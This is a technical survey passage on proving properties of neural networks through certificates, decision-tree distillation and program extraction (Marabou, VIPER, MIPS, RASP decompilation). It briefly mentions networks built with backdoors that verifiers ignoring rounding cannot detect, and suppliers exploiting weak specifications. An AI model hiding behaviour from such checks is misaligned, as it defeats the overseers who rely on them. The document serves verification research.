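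Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of the successes by hand and found that roughly 9% had specifications that were too weak and another 15% had specifications badly translated from another language. The proofs were valid, but in about a quarter of the inspected cases they proved something other than what the task's original author meant. A proof checker can't detect this because it only compares the code with the specification it receives.

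### Proving that no bad input exists

The difference between checking and finding is clearest when a network fails. Finding an input that makes the network violate its specification may take a long search, but anyone can then confirm the failure by running the network on that input. The claim that no such input exists covers every input in the declared domain, and it may have no short certificate.

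The standard hardness result concerns networks built from ReLUs, units that leave positive numbers unchanged (active) and turn negative ones into zero (inactive). Once someone fixes which units are active, the network becomes linear, and a computer can quickly check a specification that sets upper and lower limits on the inputs and outputs. But $n$ ReLUs have up to $2^n$ combinations of active and inactive units.

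*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work showing that the question "does a violating input exist?" is NP-complete even for these networks and simple limits. When the answer is "yes", the violating input is a certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time. A method that always answered the question quickly would also give a fast way to solve every other problem whose "yes" answers have such certificates. The paper also points out that a way to always produce short certificates for the answer "no" would prove that NP = coNP. Whether these two classes are equal is a major open question, and most researchers expect that they differ.

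These results are about the worst case. A particular network may have a short safety proof, especially if few of its ReLUs can switch between active and inactive on the inputs in question. This is also a reason to distill, because an engineer can choose a kind of distillate that is likely to have short proofs, even with no control over how complicated the original network is.

### Certificates from the Marabou verifier

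Isac and colleagues modified Marabou, a verifier for neural networks, to produce certificates when it finds no violation. They illustrate the method with a tiny network that has two inputs, $x_1$ between 2 and 3 and $x_2$ between −1 and 1. The first ReLU receives $b_1 = x_1 - x_2$ and outputs $f_1$. The second receives $b_2 = -2f_1$, and its output is the network's output. Marabou splits the problem into cases to show that the output cannot fall in a forbidden range, here between 0.25 and 0.5.

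1. If the first ReLU is inactive, $b_1$ is at most 0. But $x_1 - x_2$ is at least $2 - 1 = 1$, a contradiction.
2. If the first is active and the second inactive, the output is 0, which is below 0.25.
3. If both are active, $b_2$ is at least 0. But $f_1$ is at least 1, so $b_2$ is at most −2, another contradiction.

The certificate is a tree of these cases with evidence at the end of each branch. For the third case, the evidence is a list of five numbers, $(-2, 1, 0, -2, 0)$, which are multipliers for the five equations that describe the network in that case. Multiplying the equations by these numbers and adding them up gives

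$$-2x_1 + 2x_2 - b_2 = 0.$$

But the left side can be at most $-4 + 2 - 0 = -2$, so the equation can't hold. Farkas' lemma guarantees that such a list of multipliers exists whenever a set of linear constraints has no solution. The solver has to find the multipliers, while the checker only has to multiply and add. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) shows that such a check takes time proportional to the number of nonzero entries in the constraints and the length of the numbers.

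Each branch takes little computation to check, but the tree may have a great many branches. Isac and colleagues tested their method on 45 networks for the ACAS Xu collision avoidance system, with four properties each. Marabou found no violation in 113 of the 180 cases, and the certificates for those cases had over 1.46 million branches in total, about 13,000 per case. Producing the certificates added 5.7% to the running time on average, and checking them took 66.5% less time than solving.

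Checking was therefore only about three times as fast as solving. This is useful, but the gap is much smaller than for factoring, because the checker has to visit every branch of the final tree. The gap might be smaller still in normal use, because Isac and colleagues had turned off the parts of Marabou that could not yet produce evidence, and those parts speed up solving. In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) later removed facts that Marabou had learned but the proof didn't need. Their best method made proofs 37% to 82% smaller and cut checking time by 30% to 88%, but the verifier took 7% to 20% longer.

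### Why the checker has to be trustworthy

Verifiers make mistakes. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tested general software verifiers on code that implements neural networks, and found that 3% of the verdicts were wrong and most of the rest were inconclusive. The verifier Marabou uses floating-point arithmetic, so small rounding errors could add up and lead it to report that a network is safe when it isn't.

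The certificates exposed some errors of this kind. Of the 1.46 million branches, 77 failed the check, affecting 16 of the 113 cases. Because the certificates identified which branches to recheck, Isac and colleagues could give just those 77 to cvc5, a slower solver with more reliable arithmetic. It confirmed in under 20 seconds each that none contained a violation, so Marabou's verdicts had been right even though some of its evidence was wrong.

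However, a checker with a bug may accept a false certificate, and no later step will catch the mistake. Komendantskaya says the checker must be much simpler than the verifier and come with strong guarantees that its code is correct. Marabou's first checker was much simpler, but it was written in C++, used floating-point arithmetic itself and had no formal guarantee. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) describes how researchers rebuilt it in Imandra, a system for writing programs and proving things about them. The new checker uses exact arithmetic, and the researchers proved its core correct. Doing the same for Marabou itself would be close to infeasible.

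*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt et al., 2025) notes that exact arithmetic makes the checker slower. A later proposal, *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025), would store all the evidence as exact fractions, so nobody has to trust the solver's rounding.

Even a perfect checker can certify a property that the deployed program lacks, because the certificates describe the network in exact arithmetic, while the program rounds. Cordeiro and colleagues cite work that found inputs on which the deployed version of a network broke a certified property. Other researchers built networks with backdoors that no verifier can detect if it ignores rounding. So a proof about the original network can also need a step that connects the idealised network to the running program. A limit on the total rounding error would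 provide that step, by the same margin argument that applies to a distillate.

### Wentworth's objection

The alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that cases like factoring don't show that verification is easier than generation in general. The class NP consists, roughly, of problems whose solutions are easy to verify, so using those problems as evidence for the general claim is circular. His counterexample is writing a program that halts, or eventually stops. Anyone can write one, but Alan Turing proved that no method can decide for every program whether it halts.

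One reply is that the buyer doesn't have to accept every program. If a program might not halt, the buyer can send it back and ask for one that obviously halts, or for a proof. Proof-carrying code works this way. It rejects many safe programs because they arrive without a proof, so it never has to decide whether an arbitrary program is safe. More formally, checking never has to be harder than finding if one can choose the form of the proof, because the checker can, at worst, ignore the supplier and run the search itself.

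Wentworth answered that the difficulty comes from having to cover every input, especially when an adversary may be looking for a case the checker missed. He thinks it is easier to write secure software than to verify that a given piece of software is secure. His critic agreed about arbitrary software but pointed out that a correct report of a flaw is usually easy to confirm, so AI systems could help by finding flaws in each other's work. Another commenter objected that fixing one reported flaw after another never shows that none are left, just as finding a violating input is different from proving that none exist. A good chance of catching each flaw may be enough for delegating ordinary work, but it doesn't guarantee that the work has no flaws.

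When a formal specification and a proof are both available, Wentworth's argument applies mainly to whether the specification is right, and has little force against the checking. For example, if the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it, and the proof is very short. The specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input. No certificate can show that a specification captures everything its author wanted, and a clever supplier has a reason to look for what it leaves out. Wentworth has also argued that writing a formal specification is usually about as much work as writing the code. Specifying sorting seems easier than that, but specifying harmful behaviour by an AI may be harder, since nobody knows how to do it.

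Given a good specification, quick proof checking establishes the first of the two links, that the distillate meets the specification. It doesn't establish the second, that the distillate agrees with the original network on the whole declared domain, because the proof is only about the distillate's code. The second link requires a proof that no input in the domain makes the two models disagree. A disagreement is easy to confirm by running both models, but proving that none exists can be as hard as proving anything about the original network. For example, if the distillate always outputs zero, proving agreement means proving that the original network always outputs zero on that domain, which is an ordinary verification problem involving all of that network's ReLUs.

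## Decision trees extracted from neural networks

Someone who wants a distillate with short proofs can choose a decision tree, because a computer can check a tree one path at a time. A tree starts with a test on one input, such as whether a number is above a threshold, and the result determines the next test. Every chain of tests ends at a leaf, which gives the output. For example, a controller for a car that is closing on another car might have two tests and three leaves:

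1. If the gap is at most 12 metres, brake.
2. If the gap is more than 12 metres and the closing speed is above 10 metres per second, brake.
3. If the gap is more than 12 metres and the closing speed is at most 10 metres per second, coast.

Every input reaches exactly one leaf, and the tests along the way limit which inputs can reach it. Suppose the specification requires the car to brake whenever the gap is at most 10 metres. Only the third leaf outputs "coast", and no input with a gap that small can reach it, so the tree meets the specification on every input. For a tree with a thousand leaves, a computer would make a thousand such comparisons. By contrast, a network with only 50 ReLUs can have up to $2^{50}$ (about $10^{15}$) combinations of active and inactive units.

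A tree can be easy to verify but too big for a person to follow. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that one can always list the tests that led to a tree's output, but people can't work through a deep tree themselves.

In the mid-1990s, Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik wrote TREPAN, an early program for extracting trees from networks. Ordinary tree learning divides the training examples at every test, so it soon runs out of them. After ten even splits, 1,000 examples leave about one per branch. TREPAN generated new inputs that satisfied the tests so far and labeled them with the network's outputs, so it could have as many examples as it needed. It didn't need access to the network's weights.

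### VIPER

TREPAN was meant to make networks understandable. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) extracted trees to prove properties of the trees themselves. Their method, VIPER, is for reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward.

Copying such a network is harder than copying a classifier because each action affects what happens next. A tree trained only on situations that the network gets into may make one mistake and end up in a situation it has no examples of. VIPER deals with this in the same way as an older method, DAGGER:

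1. Let the network play, and record each state of the game with the network's action.
2. Train a tree on these examples.
3. Let the tree play, and record each state it reaches with the action that the network would have chosen there.
4. Add these examples to the old ones, train a new tree, and repeat. At the end, keep the best tree.

VIPER also gives more weight to the states where a mistake would be costly. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the total future reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the network afterwards, and let $a^*$ be the network's own choice. VIPER picks training examples with probability proportional to

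$$Q(s,a^*) - \min_a Q(s,a),$$

which is the cost of the worst possible action. If the network's choice is worth 20 and the worst action 19.5, the weight is 0.5. If the worst action is worth 10, the weight is 10, and the state turns up 20 times as often in training. A small tree can't copy every choice, so this helps it copy the ones that matter.

Bastani and colleagues give an artificial example of why the agreement rate is a poor guide to how well a policy performs. An agent starts in the middle of a corridor. The best policy is to go left and turn off at one particular junction, which earns 99 points. A policy of always going left differs from the best one only at that junction, but it earns nothing. Always going right differs almost everywhere, yet it takes the agent to the right-hand end of the corridor, which is worth between 98 and 99 points.

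These are the results for four tasks. The size of a tree is its number of nodes, counting both tests and leaves.

| Task | Tree size | Tree's reward | Network's reward | Property proved about the tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 | Small changes to five chosen states don't change the action |
| Toy Pong | 31 | 250 | 250 | Never loses (after a repair) |
| Balancing a pole on a moving cart | 3 | 200 | 200 | The pole stays up for the first ten steps |
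| Half-cheetah, a simulated running robot | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 | None |

For Atari Pong, the tree received numbers such as the ball's position and speed instead of the screen image. DAGGER needed 7,967 nodes to reach the same perfect score. For each of five states, it took under 3 seconds to compute how far the state could change without affecting the tree's action. Bastani and colleagues trained a separate network on the same kind of input and gave it to Reluplex, a network verifier. Reluplex took between 12 and 649 seconds for four of the states and timed out after an hour on the fifth.

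Toy Pong replaces the opponent with a wall, and Bastani and colleagues had exact equations for how the ball moves. To cover games of any length, they set out to prove that whenever the ball starts in the upper half of the screen, it returns there within 40 steps. The same argument then applies from the new position, and so on forever.

The first attempt at this proof failed. Although the tree had played perfectly in tests, the solver found that the paddle can move back and forth and miss the ball when the ball starts near the edge of the screen. Bastani and colleagues fixed this in two ways, either by adding one condition to the top of the tree or by making the paddle slightly longer. With either change, the solver proved in under 5 seconds that the tree never loses.

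The original network didn't have this fault, though Bastani and colleagues note that they couldn't tell whether it had others. The counterexample would have misled anyone using the tree to infer what the network does, and the later proof wouldn't have shown that the network never loses. But VIPER is meant to produce a tree that replaces the network, so proofs about the tree don't depend on how well the two agree. One of the repairs deliberately changed the tree's behaviour.

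The proofs depend on having a correct model of the game. The pole proof treats the motion as linear, which is a good approximation only while the pole is nearly upright. Bastani and colleagues also wanted to prove that the cart and pole settle into balance from any nearby starting state. Neither the tree nor the network did this, because the reward only required the pole to stay up. The researchers instead proved it for a tree distilled from a non-neural controller, so this result isn't about knowledge extracted from a network.

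### Work since VIPER

*MAVIPER* (2022) extended VIPER to several agents acting at once. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) found that VIPER's trees did not achieve the best possible trade-off between size and performance. One reason may be that VIPER trains its trees with CART, a 1984 algorithm that chooses each test without considering the tests below it.

Vidal and Ferry's 2026 survey describes newer algorithms that search for the best tree as a whole, which typically raises accuracy on new data by a few percentage points. SPLIT (Babbar and colleagues, 2025) optimises the top of the tree exactly and chooses the lower tests one at a time, which is much faster and gives nearly optimal trees. Brita and colleagues published another algorithm in 2025 for numerical inputs with many possible thresholds, which are common in control problems. VIPER only needs a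 way to train a tree on examples, so either algorithm could in principle replace CART.

However, some functions have no small tree, so a better algorithm can't find one. An example is the function that takes 20 yes-or-no inputs and reports whether the number of yeses is odd. Changing any one input changes the answer, so every path must test all 20, and the tree needs $2^{20}$ leaves, over a million. A decision diagram, which is like a tree except that branches can rejoin, needs only 39 tests because it just has to keep track of whether the count so far is odd or even. Whether a small distilled model exists therefore depends on the kind of model used.

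### Recovering a tree from the weights

Boix-Adserà proposes a formal definition of when distillation succeeds. It involves a source class of models, such as neural networks, and a target class, such as small decision trees. The distillation algorithm receives a source model $f$, including its weights, and random inputs from a distribution $D$. It must produce a target model $g$ such that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

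$$\Pr_{x \sim D}[g(x) \ne f(x)] \le \varepsilon.$$

If an algorithm does this for every $f$ in the source class and every distribution, it "PAC-distills" the source class into the target class. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". Here $\delta$ is the chance of failure and $\varepsilon$ is the permitted disagreement rate.

The definition is modelled on PAC-learning, in which the algorithm sees random inputs with their correct labels but doesn't have $f$. Distilling can't be harder than learning, because anyone who has $f$ can compute the labels and then run the learning algorithm, and it can be much easier. Suppose each input has 100 yes-or-no positions and a rule depends on only 5 of them. Researchers conjecture that learning such a rule from noisy examples takes about $100^5$, or ten billion, steps. But if a network has already learned the rule, one can find two inputs on which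 it gives different answers and change the first to match the second in half of the positions where they differ. The network's answer on the changed input shows which half contains a position that matters, and repeating this on that half finds one such position in about seven queries.

Decision trees are harder to recover. Boix-Adserà cites a proof that the problem is NP-hard for an algorithm that can only query the network, and avoids this limit by using the activations of the network's neurons. Let $\varphi(x)$ be the list of all these activations on input $x$. Under the linear representation hypothesis, useful features of the input are weighted sums of the activations. For a tree, the relevant features are its partial paths, so each partial path must have a list of weights $w$, none too large, such that $w \cdot \varphi(x)$ is 1 if $x$ passes every test on the path and 0 if it doesn't.

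If the network computes a small tree and the hypothesis holds, an algorithm can find the tree in two stages. The first stage starts with every condition on a single input, which makes 200 conditions for 100 yes-or-no inputs. The algorithm keeps only the conditions that a weighted sum of the activations can predict. It then extends each remaining condition by one input and checks again, repeating until it reaches the depth of the tree. In the second stage, it assembles the remaining conditions into the tree that agrees with the network most often. Boix-Adserà proves that a network can't represent very many such conditions with small weights, which keeps the search manageable.

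Boix-Adserà tested this on networks trained to imitate random trees with 100 inputs. For trees with five levels of tests, trying every possible condition would take about 2.5 billion checks. A version that kept the 1,000 best conditions at each level needed about 540,000. To the nearest percentage point, it matched four of the five trees on 100% of inputs and the fifth on 97%. A version that kept only ten conditions per level matched the trees on between 69% and 81% of inputs.

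These networks had been trained on data generated by a small tree, so there was known to be one to find. The theorem also requires yes-or-no inputs, and the time needed to extract the tree grows exponentially with its depth when the input distribution is arbitrary. If the network computes a small tree but doesn't represent the partial paths linearly, the theorem doesn't apply, and finding the tree by querying the network remains NP-hard. If the network doesn't compute a small tree, there is no small tree to recover. Boix-Adserà cites a lot of evidence that networks represent useful features linearly, but that doesn't show that a small tree built from those features would reproduce the whole network.

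Even a successfully distilled tree can disagree with the network on up to a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs, and confirming a very low disagreement rate takes many tests. If the tree matches the network on 4,603 fresh inputs drawn at random from a distribution, we can be 99% confident that they disagree on no more than 0.1% of inputs from that distribution. Lowering that limit to one in a million takes about 4.6 million inputs with no disagreements.

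### Exact matches

A single tree can agree perfectly with the original model when that model is itself made of trees. In *Born-Again Tree Ensembles*, Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer (2020) started with random forests of ten small trees that vote on the answer. For each forest, they found the smallest single tree that gives the same answer on every possible input.

The thresholds in a forest divide the input space into boxes, and the vote is the same everywhere inside a box. If every box in a region has the same answer, one leaf is enough for that region. Otherwise, the algorithm considers ways to split the region, finds the smallest tree for each side, and keeps the best combination. It stores the result for each region so it doesn't solve the same problem twice. Vidal and colleagues prove that finding the smallest tree is NP-hard, and so is just checking that a given tree matches the forest.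 On six ordinary datasets, however, their algorithm took from a fraction of a second to about 23 minutes.

The exact tree can be smaller or larger than the forest. On one dataset, the forests had about 43 leaves in total and the smallest exact trees had 12. On a breast cancer dataset, the forests had 61 leaves, but the shallowest exact trees averaged 2,279, and even the trees with the fewest leaves had 890. Vidal and colleagues then removed every split that had no training examples on one side. This cut the shallowest breast cancer trees to 36 leaves and reduced accuracy only from 95.3% to 94.6%.

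Most of the exact tree was therefore needed only to match the forest on inputs unlike any in the training data. Some of these inputs are impossible, such as a pregnant man, but others might just be rare. The pruned tree is easier to read and almost as accurate, but it may not match the forest on a rare input.

A further problem with neural networks is that the boundaries between their answers are usually slanted. Suppose a network takes two numbers between 0 and 1 and answers yes when the first is larger. A tree that tests one number at a time can only approximate this diagonal boundary with a staircase. With 250 equal steps, the tree has 500 leaves and still disagrees with the network on 0.1% of the square. A test that compares the two numbers directly would solve this example, but a large network has far more boundaries and many more inputs. Vidal and colleagues say that exact faithfulness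 is typically unachievable for neural networks.

One can still get exact agreement on part of the input space. Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019), in *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, extract rules from the pattern of active and inactive ReLUs. In their small example, the first layer has two ReLUs, which receive $x_1 - x_2$ and $x_1 + x_2$. If the first is active and the second is inactive, the rest of the network always gives class 1. This produces a rule that matches the network wherever it applies:

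$$\text{if } x_1 > x_2 \text{ and } x_1 + x_2 \le 0, \text{ answer class 1.}$$

For a larger network, one can run the first few layers and check whether the ReLUs there match a proven pattern. If they do, the rule gives the answer; otherwise, the rest of the network runs as usual. The combined system always gives the same output as the original network.

Gopinath and colleagues tried this on one of the ACAS Xu aircraft networks. A pattern in the fifth layer, which indicated that no turn was needed, covered 109,417 of their 384,221 sample inputs. They had to make the pattern stricter twice before they could prove a rule based on it. The proof then took under five minutes.

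Such rules can also help to prove that a set of inputs to the original network always leads to a certain output. The proof has two parts, showing that those inputs always produce the pattern and that the pattern always produces the output. For one property, this reduced the verifier's time from 31 minutes to 7. The pattern in that proof fixed 48 of the layer's 50 ReLUs, so it was hardly readable by a person.

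Gopinath and colleagues also used rules to speed up a digit classifier, but they tested these rules on 5,000 images instead of proving them. Using the rules cut running time by 22% and lowered accuracy from 99.43% to 99.03%. Because the rules were not proven, the combined system was no longer guaranteed to match the original.

### Rudin's objection

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018), Cynthia Rudin argues that people should use interpretable models instead of using one model to explain another. A simple explanation that always matched the network could replace it, but one that doesn't always match is wrong about some inputs, and people may not know which ones.

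VIPER is consistent with the first half of this argument, since it discards the network and uses the tree, but the network was still needed to find the tree. Bastani and colleagues also tried an older method that trains a tree by reinforcement learning, without first training a network to copy. On the pole task, that method got a reward of only 104 after 200,000 practice runs, while VIPER reached the maximum of 200.

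The second half is a serious problem for anyone who keeps using the network and draws conclusions from an imperfect copy, but it doesn't rule out every such conclusion. A numerical output that is slightly wrong everywhere can still support a proof if the error has a known limit. The rules that Gopinath and colleagues proved are correct wherever they apply, and the original network handles all other cases.

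Rudin's advice depends on whether an interpretable model can be accurate enough. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) questions whether high-stakes decisions ever require a black box, and says most people don't try to build an interpretable model. Vidal and Ferry give this view some support, noting that many different models often have nearly the same accuracy on a task and that some of them may be simple. But they also say single decision trees are rarely competitive on complex prediction tasks.

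Wood-Doughty, Cachola and Dredze (2021), in *Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions*, tested an alternative on one such task. A network with over six million parameters predicted which of 8,922 diagnosis and procedure codes applied to each hospital discharge summary. For each code, the researchers trained a simple linear model to imitate the network's output using only the words in the summary. On average, 70% of the network's eight highest-ranked codes for each summary were correct, compared with 48% for the imitating models and 55% for linear models trained directly on the correct codes. Wood-Doughty and colleagues suggest that the imitating models scored low partly because their outputs hadn't been put on a common scale.

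A hospital would get more codes wrong with either simple model, so it has a reason to keep the network. Wood-Doughty and colleagues reply to Rudin that no after-the-fact explanation can be perfectly faithful, but one can measure how faithful it is and decide whether that is enough for a particular use. Before using the simple model to explain an important prediction, one can also check that both models agree on it.

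This is a reasonable reply if the explanation only has to help a person review a decision, although two models may reach the same answer in different ways. The experiment also tested only one kind of simple model, so it doesn't rule out an interpretable model that does as well as the network.

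## Programs recovered from small trained networks

Some functions that have no small decision tree can be computed by a very short program. For example, a program can tell whether a list contains an odd number of yeses by storing one bit and flipping it at every yes, and the same few lines work for 20 inputs or 20,000. Programs can be this short because they have loops and memory, which also makes them a natural choice for distilling a network that processes a sequence.

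Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, extracted programs from recurrent networks, which read their input one item at a time. Their method, MIPS, is the automated tool behind the binary-addition example in Tegmark's 2023 talk. A recurrent network keeps a short list of numbers, called its hidden state, and updates it after every item. If $x_i$ is the $i$-th item, $h_i$ the hidden state after reading it and $y_i$ the output at that point, then

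$$h_i = f(h_{i-1}, x_i), \qquad y_i = g(h_i).$$

Here $f$ and $g$ are small feedforward networks. In binary addition, each item is a pair of bits, one from each number, with the lowest bits first. The output is the corresponding bit of the sum.

### How MIPS extracts addition

MIPS first looks for the smallest network that can do the task. It trains larger and larger networks until one correctly answers all 65,536 examples in a test batch, then searches for smaller ones that also succeed. For addition, it found a network with a hidden state of two numbers.

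The addition network's hidden state is two numbers, so each state can be plotted as a point. When Michaud and colleagues plotted about 10,000 of these states, the points fell into four tight clusters. As in addition by hand, only the carry passes from one column to the next, and the state also has to hold the current output bit. Each of these is 0 or 1, so four clusters are enough to cover every combination.

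MIPS treats each cluster as a single state. This turns the network into a finite state machine, a fixed set of states with a table that gives the next state for every current state and input. With four states and four possible pairs of bits, the table has 16 rows. Nothing in the clusters indicates what they mean, so MIPS tries all 24 ways of labelling them with two bits and keeps the labelling that leads to the shortest program. This becomes impractical as the number of clusters grows, because 16 clusters have about 21 trillion labellings.

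The last step is symbolic regression, a search for a formula that reproduces the table. For bits, MIPS can always list the combinations that give a 1. If the order of the bits doesn't matter, it also tries a formula based on how many of them are 1, and it keeps the shortest formula that works. Let $b$ be the carry and let $c$ and $d$ be the two new bits. The formulas for addition are:

- the output is 1 if $b + c + d$ is odd, and 0 otherwise;
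- the new carry is 1 if $b + c + d$ is more than 1, and 0 otherwise.

MIPS puts these formulas inside a standard Python loop. This is how the program adds 7 (111 in binary) and 3 (11):

| Column | Bit of 7 | Bit of 3 | Carry in | Total | Output | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ones | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Twos | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Fours | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Eights | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

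The output, read from the bottom up, is 1010, or 10 in decimal. Engineers call this procedure a ripple-carry adder. Neither MIPS nor the network was given the procedure, and the network was trained only on examples of sums.

When a task involves whole numbers instead of bits, the hidden states tend to form a grid. MIPS finds the whole numbers each point stands for with a method Michaud and colleagues call an integer autoencoder. Suppose the hidden state is a single number that takes the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. All the gaps are multiples of 1.5, so MIPS can rewrite the values as $1.5 \times \{1, 2, 4, 5\} + 0.2$ and work with 1, 2, 4 and 5. For hidden states with more dimensions, it uses areas and volumes instead of gaps. It then fits a linear formula with whole-number coefficients or, if the rule isn't linear, tries every formula of up to six symbols.

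Rotating or stretching a network's hidden state leaves its outputs the same if the weights are adjusted to compensate. Training produces one of these equivalent versions more or less at random, so the weights look meaningless. MIPS therefore first converts them to a standard form and rounds any weight within 0.01 of a whole number to that number.

This step can make a program much easier to understand. For a network that adds the last five numbers in a list, the program without this step has five variables that start at 198, −11, −3, 483 and 0, and one of its updates is $b - c - d - e + x + 480$. With the step, the program stores the last five numbers and adds them up. Both programs give the correct sum for every list of whole numbers.

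### What MIPS could and couldn't extract

Michaud and colleagues tested MIPS on 62 tasks that involve turning one or two lists into another, such as finding the largest number so far or simulating a weight on a spring. MIPS produced a fully correct program for 32 of them. GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's latest model, solved 30 when asked to work out each rule from examples and write the code. MIPS solved 13 tasks that GPT-4 Turbo didn't, GPT-4 Turbo solved 11 that MIPS didn't, and 19 remained unsolved.

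The comparison is rough, because GPT-4 saw only a pair of ten-number lists for each task and had three attempts, while the networks trained on millions of examples. Newer language models would probably do better. But a language model's score matters little for checking a network, because code written from a few examples contains no information about how the network works.

Michaud and colleagues chose tasks they expected a recurrent network to learn, and dropped any task on which training fell short of 100% accuracy. Every network given to MIPS had therefore learned its task. MIPS recovered programs from 32 of these small networks and failed on the other 30, though people know a short program for nearly all of those 30 tasks.

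Michaud and colleagues describe two main reasons for MIPS's failures. In some networks, the hidden states are close to a grid but noisy, so a few entries in the table are wrong and no simple formula fits all of them. A person could guess the rule from the table, but MIPS requires an exact fit. Other networks don't have a fixed set of states. A network that finds the more frequent of two numbers, for example, stores information in a continuously varying quantity, so there are no clusters to label.

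MIPS recovered a program for binary addition but failed at addition in bases 3 to 7, although the rule differs only in the size of a carry. The base-3 network is almost the same size as the binary one, with two numbers in its hidden state and a layer of five units instead of four. A short program for base 3 certainly exists, and the network passed its tests, so the failure must lie in the extraction. Michaud and colleagues note that many of the unsuccessful cases only just failed.

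A correct program can also be more complicated than the task requires. For the rule "output 1 if both bits are 1", MIPS wrote a program with two state variables and a formula with six cases. One variable holds some information about earlier pairs of bits that never affects the output. MIPS built its table from the network's hidden states, so the network presumably stores this information too. A shorter program would match the outputs equally well but describe the network less accurately.

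### The proof about the addition program

Michaud and colleagues then translated the addition program by hand into Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. They published a proof that, for any two lists of exactly ten bits, the program gives the same answer as Dafny's ten-bit addition. That addition drops any carry out of the top column, so 1,023 + 1 gives 0. The published proof is narrower than Tegmark described in his talk, where he said it covers "any numbers whatsoever". There are $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, pairs of ten-bit lists, so a computer could also have checked the program by running it on all of them.

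A general proof isn't much harder. After the first $i$ columns, let $S_i$ and $T_i$ be the numbers formed by the bits read so far, $Y_i$ the number formed by the output bits, and $b_i$ the carry. The claim is that

$$S_i + T_i = Y_i + 2^i b_i.$$

At the start, everything is zero, so the claim holds. Each new column adds $2^i(c + d)$ to the left side. The program's two formulas ensure that $b_i + c + d$ equals the new output bit plus twice the new carry, so the right side grows by the same amount. The claim therefore holds after every column, however long the numbers are. The proof is short because the program has an explicit variable for the carry, whereas the network spreads the same information over two numbers with no obvious meaning.

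The proof is about the program and doesn't by itself establish anything about the network. The evidence about the network is its correct answers on a test batch of 65,536 examples, which covers at most a sixteenth of the possible pairs. It would be easy to run the network on all 1,048,576 pairs and compare its answers with the program's, which would settle whether the two agree on all ten-bit numbers.

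For longer numbers, the network's hidden state might slowly drift out of its clusters. To rule this out, one could define a region around each of the four clusters and prove that each of the four input pairs takes the network from any point in a region to the region given in the table. This would take 16 proofs about a very small network. If the network also gives the right output everywhere in each region and starts inside the correct one, it must match the program on inputs of any length. Such a proof would be possible only because the network has so few states.

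### Translating a transformer exactly

A transformer keeps a list of numbers for every position in the input sequence. In each layer, components called attention heads move information between positions, and a small feedforward network, or MLP, then transforms the list at each position separately.

RASP is a programming language whose operations mirror these steps. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, use a version with four main operations:

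- *select* gives a score to each pair of positions;
- *aggregate* turns the scores into weights and averages a variable over the current and earlier positions;
- an *element-wise operation* transforms the variables at each position, as an MLP does;
- *project* turns a variable into scores for the possible next symbols.

Every program starts with two variables, one for the symbol at each position and one for the position itself. Inside a transformer these are mixed together, because the network adds the numbers for the symbol, $t$, to the numbers for the position, $p$. An attention head computes its score for two positions by multiplying their lists through a matrix $M$. Since each list is a sum, the score splits into four parts:

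$$(t + p)^{\top} M (t' + p') = t^{\top} M t' + t^{\top} M p' + p^{\top} M t' + p^{\top} M p'.$$

Each part becomes one *select* line in the program. The head's output splits in the same way, into an average of the symbol numbers and an average of the position numbers, which become two new variables for the next layer.

The obstacle is layer normalisation, which divides each list by the spread of its values. That spread depends on all the parts together, so one can't normalise them separately. Huang and colleagues therefore assume that dividing by a fixed constant would work just as well, which they call the linear layer norm assumption. They prove that if this assumption holds exactly, the transformer has a RASP program that gives the same output on every input. This equivalence is the full second link, and it comes directly from the weights without any testing.

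The program's size is a problem. In a network with four heads per layer, each variable produces four more, and splitting the MLP into a separate piece for each input doubles the total. The number of variables grows tenfold with each layer, from 2 at the start to 20,000 after four layers. Each head also needs a *select* line for every pair of variables that enters its layer. In the fourth layer, 2,000 variables and four heads require 16 million such lines. The complete program for a four-layer network has 16,201,616 lines, while a one-layer network with four heads needs only 56. By the same count, the smallest GPT-2 model, with 12 layers of 12 heads, would need about $6 \times 10^{32}$ lines.

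So the exact program is no easier to check than the network. But its variables refer to symbols and positions instead of arbitrary internal numbers, so any part that remains after simplification may be readable.

### Cutting the program down

Huang and colleagues shorten the program by testing which parts matter. They attach an adjustable gate to each connection in the network. Closing a gate replaces the information passing through it with a constant, which is a form of ablation. Training adjusts the gates and the constants to keep the outputs close to the original network's while closing as many gates as possible. The method avoids writing out the millions of lines by first removing whole connections between components, then individual paths through those that remain, and finally individual *select* terms.

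The next step replaces the remaining numerical tables and MLPs with simple operations from a library, such as "choose the position with the same symbol" or "keep only the largest entry". Huang and colleagues accept a replacement only if the program still matches the network well enough. In their published programs, this step replaced 34% of the *select* operations, 30% of the *project* operations and 19% of the MLPs. For the rest, a person has to inspect a table of numbers and work out what it does.

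On the task of finding the most frequent symbol in a string, both the 56-line program and the 16-million-line program shrank to the same three lines. The shorter program averages the symbol variable over the whole string, which gives the share of each symbol, and outputs the symbol with the largest share.

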